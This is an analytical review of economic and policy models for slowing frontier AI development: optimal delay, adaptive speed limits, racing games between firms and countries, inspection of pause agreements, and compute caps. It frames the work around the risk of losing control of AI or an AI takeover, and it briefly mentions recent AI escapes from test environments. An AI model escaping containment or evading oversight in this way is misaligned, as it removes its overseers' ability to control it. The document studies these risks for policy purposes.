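The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a middling rate. If progress is very fast, most of the work is done within a year or two. If it is very slow, people die waiting while safety barely improves, so in the model it is best to launch at a 50% chance of extinction. Discounting future years lengthens the best delay in this version, because the distant centuries count for less. With a 3% yearly discount, the best delay at 10% progress grows from 9.4 years to about 11.

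Bostrom expects safety research to advance in a burst once researchers have the actual system to study, rather than at a steady rate. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months and still fast for about a year. Under that assumption, the best plan is usually to pause for months or a few years between building the system and fully deploying it. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to speed up development before the pause. This is nearly the reverse of a constant rate limit, and it agrees with Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

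In another version, developers test the system during the pause, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. This policy sets a condition for launch more than it limits speed. Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait.

The most serious objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Human extinction is then only as bad as eight billion separate deaths, and everyone who might have lived later is ignored. He leaves the wider view for future work, and notes that his own 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best on that view if they made extinction less likely. If the model's aim is changed to the survival of humanity, the danger of waiting is extinction from other causes, perhaps 0.1% a year, instead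 of a death rate of 2.5%. Starting from a 50% risk with 10% progress a year, it is then best to wait until the risk is below 1%, which takes about 38 years instead of nine.

Many living people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom answers that old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's concern for their grandparents. But this answer covers only living relatives, and he concedes that some people care about generations not yet born.

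Averaging over existing people also hides disagreement among them. The old and the ill gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people have time to wait for better odds. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worse off would favour going faster. A healthy 20-year-old could reasonably object to facing a high risk of death for other people's benefit.

### A limit set by someone who knows less

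Bostrom's decision-maker knows the odds and controls the launch. In practice a company controls the technology, understands it better than the regulator does, and may gain more than other people if it succeeds. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what rule a regulator should set for such a company.

In their model the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. In each period the company decides how far to scale it up, and it can't scale back down. The company learns by doing, for example from what happens when more customers use the technology. It also learns by waiting, for example when a slow side effect appears. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the benefits.

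An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps on the scale of the technology, one for each period. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned by then, and never sets it below the previous one. The company may choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. The best caps are the levels the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Unlike a simple rate limit of a fixed amount r per year, an adaptive speed limit lets a company that has stayed far below the cap jump up to it in one period.

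Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule, including any schedule of taxes, guarantees society a better result in the worst case, across everything the company might secretly learn and any size of its private stake. The second is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace with a clearly better one. The regulator therefore doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, and the company has nothing to gain by rushing or stalling in the hope of a different rule.

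The proof starts with the case where the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then beat the regulator choosing the scale directly, which puts an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee. The proof then shows that society does at least as well when the company knows more. The company stays below the cap only if it has bad news or expects news worth waiting for. Since it is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society to want it to hold back.

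For example, suppose each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, and the company bears only a third of the loss. Leaving aside the value of waiting, the company wants to expand whenever it thinks the technology is more than 50% likely to be beneficial, while society would want the likelihood to be above 75%. Below 50%, both would want to stop. Between 50% and 75%, the company would keep expanding against society's interest unless the cap stopped it.

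A tax works less well because the company can drift into overconfidence. The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers technologies whose harms are rare and huge, such as a pandemic from a laboratory. Each month without a disaster makes the company a little more optimistic, perhaps just enough to keep going, until it is far past the point where society would have stopped. In that paper, people learn only by doing, and the best guarantee comes from a fixed fee and a hard quota, which is a level cap. Time matters in the 2026 model because people can learn by waiting.

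The theorems make the strong assumptions that there is one company with no rivals, and that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly, though nobody has a good unit for AI capability. The company may ignore most of the harm it does, but the theorems also assume that it can't profit from a technology that harms everyone else, which some real companies do.

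The theorems also don't favour a low speed. A regulator who was confident that AI was safe would set the caps so high that they had no effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, through research or new institutions. The same kind of rule remains best, but someone still has to supply the rate at which waiting improves safety.

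### A risk ceiling and a deadline

The economist Li Gan tries to quantify that kind of rate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper studies a regulator that promises to keep monthly hazard below a ceiling and to ensure that no advance comes more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Gan assumes that an AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research accumulates knowledge, and each addition cuts the hazard of every later model by some percentage.

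Most of the important inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. They suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. They put the chance of losing control of AI along the way at 75%, and think a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan also assumes, for example, that compute doubles every six months and that half the hazard is state hazard. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5% to 10%.

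Without any safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

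That seemingly comfortable margin depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same knowledge would take 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed productivity, no rule can keep both promises, because even a company that did only safety research couldn't learn fast enough.

A real plan must also leave some compute for building the more capable models. Gan's solution is "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months the company stops advancing capability and spends all its compute on safety. It then goes through the original 18 months of development at the original speed, one year late. Because its compute has quadrupled during the pause, capability research that used to need half of it now needs an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety.

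Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. If research is as productive as assumed, the plan leaves a 2% chance, compared with 75% at full speed.

Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. That figure makes the plan sound easier than it is, since customers get nothing for the first 30 months. A company with no customers for that long would need somebody else to pay for its chips. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

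After the pause, the company advances exactly as fast as it would have done anyway, so the plan isn't a rate limit in the ordinary sense. The risk falls because most of the safety research comes before the dangerous steps, and because so much compute goes into it. The ceiling itself offers little protection, since a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe.

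Gan finds that a pause works best at the start, whereas Bostrom would pause near the end. In Gan's scenario, the late models are already dangerous while the company holds them back, and three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. A pause that late adds a lot of exposure and can reduce only the little hazard that remains. Bostrom mostly treats a finished system as safe until people deploy it, and he expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have that system. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine.

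Recent escapes from test environments are some evidence against treating an undeployed system as harmless. But neither formal model uses data on how fast safety research improves when researchers have better AI systems to study.

In Gan's model, an early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. The company's compute keeps growing during the pause, so it then gets through the most dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points. The result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ = 1. If ζ is greater than 1, the faster progress after the pause could add more danger than it removes. This is the concern of people who warn about an overhang, meaning capability that developers can gain quickly once a limit ends.

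### Taking compute from customers or from research

A company can do more safety research without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the extra compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The company in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

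Taking the compute from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays each advance in capability and so gives safety researchers more time before it arrives. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it ends.

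Which source is better therefore depends on how much of the company's compute customers can use afterwards. If they can use more than 63.5% of it, finishing on time is valuable to them and they are the better source. If they can use less, delay harms them little and capability research should contribute as well.

Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 0.4% of five years' services. Taking compute only from customers, and spending more of it on safety early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. So when customers can lose only this little, nearly all of the available risk reduction comes from doing more safety research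 rather than from slowing down.

That changes if society will give up more, since each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last. It also changes if capability research starts with a larger share of compute. Above a research share of 64%, slowing research becomes the less harmful source of compute even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan points to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Some of that may not be capability research, but the answer for a real company may still differ from the answer for Gan's imaginary one.

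### How productive is safety research?

Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict system of safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, treating that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. The assumed productivity of safety research, which makes delay look worthwhile, therefore comes from a forecast that a measure similar to delay would reduce risk.

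Bostrom's r measures much the same thing as Gan's rate, which is equivalent to removing about 64% of the risk each year. At that rate, and with a starting risk of 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 3.4 years. The best delay would be about 13 years if safety research removed 10% of the risk a year. If safety research removed none, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be zero, and a permanent cap on capability research in Gan's model would make catastrophe more likely.

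Nobody has measured this quantity. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how much a lower count reduces the chance of losing control of AI. No such catastrophe has happened, so they have no failures to compare with the amount of research done. Amodei argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones, but this gives the direction of the change, not its size.

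Even a rough lower bound on productivity would be valuable. If a regulator has to allow for productivity as low as 0.69 of Gan's assumed value, keeping both promises by learning and then replaying loses 13% of five years' services. If it could rule out anything below the assumed value, the smallest loss under a plan of that kind would be 4.1%.

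## Models of rivalry and whether limits would hold

Most models of the best speed for capability gains have a single developer that obeys whatever limit the modeller sets. Real developers have rivals, and if companies or governments drop a limit as soon as it threatens their lead, it never slows capability gains. The case for the limit then fails, because it depends on that slowdown.

### Two firms that choose their speed

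Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government force. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in preparing institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both face a risk that can grow as the leader gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

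Until then, a firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival, so α is larger than β.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much growth during a long pause and their existing capability would stay dangerous throughout (state hazard). When one firm is ahead, it stops at its preferred distance above the threshold and waits, while the other races to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops.

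A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing only its own. The equilibria are easiest to find when the hazard is a constant λ at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β a year, compared with g(α − β) if both pace. Both racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth but exposes them to a hazard of λ. A firm that paces while its rival races loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival doesn't slow down with it.

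Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and g is one half. The two amounts are then 5% and 20% a year, and they divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below 5%, only racing is an equilibrium. The firms would rather both race than both pace.
- Between 5% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 20%, only pacing is an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows down, the leader gains by holding back while it is ahead.

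Reassurance matters more than force in the middle region, as it does in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Below 5%, firms would break any limit that nobody enforced.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that follow the threshold then give up less growth. If g rises to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 2% and 8%. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience favours it too if the hazard keeps rising with distance, because the worst danger then comes late in the race.

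The firms in the model agree on the hazard, but real companies disagree, and one that believes the hazard is 2% may race even if the true figure is 15%. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so this model too assumes that safety improves with time. It does show that competition alone needn't make restraint impossible.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version of their model in which capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

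When the hazard is low, firms race however short the lag is, and when it is high enough, they can sustain pacing at any lag. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short. With the numbers above, a hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 20%, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 11 months. At a hazard of 6%, it is about five months.

External evaluators working inside the companies, as METR's have done, would shorten the lag. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited reports of how companies use their compute, which might also shorten it.

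### Three companies and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much competition would speed up AI companies. The scenario, taken from Gan's earlier papers, assumes that full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. One company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

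A company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize share and κ measures how much arriving early helps. In Gan's example, with three companies, this is about 0.083. If a rule slowed all three together, a cut of r, or 0.0025, would be enough, because none would lose ground to the others. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the hazard it adds.

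| Arrangement | Compute in capability research | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company nearly stops and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | not reported | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No rule, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
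| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one company nearly stops, it reduces risk by 18 percentage points, only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to everyone. This supports the claim in *Pacing the Frontier* that companies can't usefully slow down alone, though the reduction is still large for one company.

The model can't show that real companies go fast because of the prize, since Gan chose κ to make the companies race at 50%. It does show that impatience and shared danger alone are too weak to explain that speed in this scenario. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the prize accounts for less of the difference. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies race at 50%. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below that threshold.

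Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal safety controls and outside audits, but sets no speed limit and no penalties. In the model, if the accord led every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If there were also a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4%.

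In the model, companies would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. But foreign rivals could read the findings too.

### An agreement that weakens with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a rival country that is six months behind the leader. At first, the rival gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the rival loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A near-halt was best for three companies when there was no foreign rival, but here it would let the rival overtake the leader after about 14 months.

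A unilateral slowdown can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on its timing. If both countries race, the modelled chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%. A monthly risk ceiling instead raises it to 97%, because it slows the leader late and lets the rival catch up when models are most dangerous. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the rival must also finish safely, the early pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

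Both countries could pause together, but each would then be tempted to advance in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. A secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

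Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. A programme takes 12 months if it begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after a year and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to discover a later programme and must inspect more intensively, which costs more. By month 18.9, the inspections cost as much as either country gains from cooperating.

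| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

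Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. The baseline also assumes a much less dangerous race than the scenario does. With the scenario's 80% risk, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so threatening to restart it wouldn't deter anyone. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

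A fixed gap in capability gives less and less protection as compute grows, and this result is more trustworthy than the dates. A five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, would probably also need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips.

### Whether America can afford to slow down

In Lawfare, critics of American policy say it rests partly on the belief that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. The columnist Thiessen (2026) defends that belief in *The AI danger that matters most?*, arguing that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a lost lead may be impossible to recover because better AI builds better AI.

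Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American companies' lead over Chinese ones at six to nine months. If leads already grew the way Brose describes, American companies should be pulling far ahead. Chinese companies may be staying close by copying, as in Gan's model. But AI has only recently begun to do much AI research, so the past gap is weak evidence against Brose.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Wang's figure is about seven times. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI.

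A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that this lead makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square-root relationship that Gan assumes. The American company could therefore cut its research compute by about 70% and still match its counterpart's speed. This argument supports slowing research to roughly half speed, a much smaller reduction than the near-halt under Gan's common rule.

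Parrack adds that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many of them. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models, since a lead is worth little if China can steal them. The delay might also be smaller than people expect. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

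Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while America can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can supply compute to a few priority projects. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally and one Chinese project had all of China's one unit, each company would have only 2.25 times the Chinese project's compute and would do research about 1.5 times as fast. CSIS also notes that a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling harder.

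Another objection is that export controls might fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes their enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling. Better security at American companies may matter more than export controls. In Gan's model, the rival takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if it learns from the leader at half the rate, and 1.3 months longer if its research capacity grows at half the rate. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the models Chinese companies could imitate or steal would be less advanced.

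Parrack also considers whether America might lose its lead by accident. A compute ratio can't rule this out, because a government that wants to slow down just enough has to know how fast its rival is moving. That is hard to know when progress is hidden, whether the rivals are countries or firms.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. That is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because they fear America would lose, but it doesn't cover a long pause.

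Parrack's numbers are less encouraging for an agreement with China. If compute has square-root returns, a rival with 1/3.5 of the leader's compute does its own research at about 53% of the leader's speed, whereas Gan's baseline assumes 13%. Even with a rival at only 42%, the agreement in Gan's model fails after 2.5 months. Unless inspections were much cheaper, an agreement between rivals as close as Parrack describes might not hold at all.

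### Whom a limit would protect

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, among them the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Someone could use Gan's model of competing companies to justify shutting out competitors, because in the model the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53% when there are two companies instead of three. But the model leaves out prices and customers, so it can't show whether the critics are right or how much harm two companies with little competition would do.

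How much a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. If every company must use the same share of its compute for research, the leader stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for its rival to catch up. An established company that supports only the equal-share limit deserves more suspicion than one that would accept pacing.

### Losing the ability to impose a limit

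In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that governments may want to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen. Four look reversible, such as AI companies' growing political influence or a refusal to admit inspectors. Six would be hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that governments can't track. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

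Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 chips after five years. At the fast end, it would take about 28 after two years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 28 chips fit in an ordinary room. Gan's clock is based only on the growth of compute, so better algorithms would make it run faster.

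Finished models are even harder to control. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes only a few. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett recommends acting early, because people may not recognise the point of no return when it comes. A RAND strategy paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* also advises the United States to preserve its options, partly by developing technology to verify agreements. Governments could track chips and train inspectors now without slowing AI development.

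Barnett's argument conflicts with Bostrom's plan to build superintelligence and then pause before fully deploying it. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can only give substantial help in developing a harmful successor. By that standard, building the system is already a change that governments can almost never undo, and Bostrom's pause would begin only after it.

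## Limits on computing power and their simulated effect

Governments that want to slow AI need something they can find and count, and chips are the best candidate. AI companies need chips to train models and to run the experiments that show how to train better ones. Outside China, Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, so a regulator has few suppliers to watch. Companies also track closely who uses their chips and for what, so auditors can start from those records.

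Several researchers have simulated how much a limit on compute would slow AI progress. These simulations test only the first step in the argument for a speed limit, which is that the limit slows capability gains. They don't model anyone using the extra time to reflect, so the delay would be the same whether a company spent that time on safety or on marketing.

### Four designs

A cap on single training runs forbids any run that uses more than a set number of calculations. Big runs are hard to hide, but they are a small part of the work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts final training runs at about 10% of a company's research compute, though that figure comes mostly from one company in one year. The cap doesn't restrict the rest, which goes into things like experiments and generating data, so researchers keep learning how to get more out of a run of the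 permitted size.

A cap on a company's total research compute also limits its experiments, so it comes closest to slowing algorithmic progress. It is harder to enforce, because experiments run as many small jobs, and it takes time to work, because today's experiments mostly improve later models. The essay therefore combines three measures: a hard cap on each company's research compute per year, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a cap on single runs to prevent a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. A company with an approved safety case would get a larger allowance.

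Either cap can rise on a schedule. The essay argues for this over a pause because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful. A slowly rising cap that lasts through the dangerous period makes that period longer, whereas a six-month pause that ends too early only delays it.

The fourth design controls how a company divides its chips. In its summer 2026 proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested that at least 70% of compute should serve customers and 25% go to safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the Project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would therefore help its competitors. The safety share would start at around 5% and rise once the rules seemed to work. Companies could keep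 earning money, unlike in Gan's plan, where customers get nothing for 30 months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement is much stricter than any of these. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a fixed size, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, while leaving existing AI applications available. The ban on research deals with the main weakness of a cap on single runs, but inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres. The agreement is a level cap that holds until development can go ahead safely, and it sets no speed for reaching that point.

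### The 15% cap

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean made the most concrete proposal so far, which begins with disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the user, the model and whether the output feeds into training. It would convert hours on different chips into hours on a standard one, such as Nvidia's H100. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by type. Work that improves capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the share of computing power used for each type of work, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

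In Larsen and Dean's example, a company puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 19% into serving customers. Another 4% goes to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to research with little effect on capabilities, while 7% sits idle. They would cap the capability share at 15% from January 2027 and let the other uses expand.

They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research by AIs rapidly speeds up progress. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement.

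Cutting research compute by more than three-quarters gains only one year, perhaps because the cap is a share of a growing total. If the company's compute triples every year, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one after about 16 months. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, this takes 22 months. The company then has as much research compute as it had before the cap, and that amount keeps growing at the old rate. A constant percentage therefore sets the company back only once, and the percentage would have to keep falling to keep growth down.

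### How the AI Futures Model turns compute into progress

The AI Futures Project's simulations use its AI Futures Model, which represents an AI's capability by its effective training compute, meaning the amount of computation used to train it, adjusted for software efficiency. Software efficiency improves with research effort, which depends on compute for experiments and on human and AI labour. Each improvement takes more effort than the last, but better AIs supply more labour, which speeds up the search for better software.

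The original model works badly when a company suddenly loses nine-tenths of its research compute, because it multiplies all the compute ever spent on training by today's software efficiency. If that total falls by nine-tenths, the company's best AI immediately becomes far less capable in the model, even though the company still has it. If the total stays the same, the model applies the gains from each new algorithm to training that finished years ago, so the cut hardly matters.

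A modified version values each calculation at the software efficiency of the day it took place:

dE/dt = T × S

E is effective compute, T is the number of training calculations per year and S is software efficiency. The growth rate of E is TS/E, so when T falls to a tenth, the growth rate immediately falls to a tenth too. But S keeps improving while E barely grows, so the growth rate of E recovers until it matches that of S, which determines it from then on.

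Software also improves more slowly after the cut, for two reasons. First, researchers can run fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. Second, the company has less compute for training, so it needs better software than before to reach any given capability, and the easy improvements run out sooner.

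Let β measure how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth that the same research effort produces. If a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10^α, the whole climb becomes slower by a factor of

N = 10^((α + β)/(1 + β)).

With a 2.5-fold loss of research effort, this gives:

| β | How many times slower |
|---|---|
| 0 (improvements never get harder to find) | 2.5 |
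| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| Very large | 10 |

Simulations that sample from the model's whole range of assumptions give a median slowdown factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Takeoff (the climb from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence) would then last nine years instead of 18 months. If computing power is cut two years before coding is fully automated, the median factor falls to about five.

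Both the fast and the slow simulations freeze compute at the start of takeoff. Without a limit, a real company's compute would keep growing, so a cut combined with a freeze would cause more delay than the factor of six implies. A cut that let compute grow again afterwards would cause less delay. The modified version also assumes that a company can always keep improving its existing model. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, losing compute would slow progress more.

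Most of the uncertainty comes from the present rate of software progress, which outsiders can't easily measure. The other important input is the effect of compute on research, and the estimate of it comes from asking AI researchers what they think they would achieve with more or less compute. They know their own work, but few have had to do it with a tenth as many chips.

### Slower growth in compute

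Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study what happens if compute keeps growing, but less quickly. They measure capability by METR's task length and assume it depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Only experiment compute X improves algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) X^λ

When X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiment compute grow together, and task length rises as a power of AC, task length grows at a rate proportional to that of compute. Task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew half as fast, task length would double about every 14 months, and a sixteenfold increase would take about 56 months instead of 28.

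Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well, explaining 91% of the variation in task length that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, though the largest models fell a little below the line. This supports the claim about training compute, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, an assumption the result depends on just as much.

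Under that second assumption, no amount of AI labour can replace experiments, so software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion. The assumption already looks doubtful. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before, and METR thinks AI was the main cause of the speed-up. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. If so, a cap would slow progress considerably, but by less than Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies.

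Compute growth may also slow without any law. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, rather than 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, which would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A cap that only matched this slowdown would add no delay, so a cap's effect has to be measured against a forecast that already includes the slowdown.

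### Getting more from each chip

A compute cap works less well the more companies can improve what they get from each chip. Some evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

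Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

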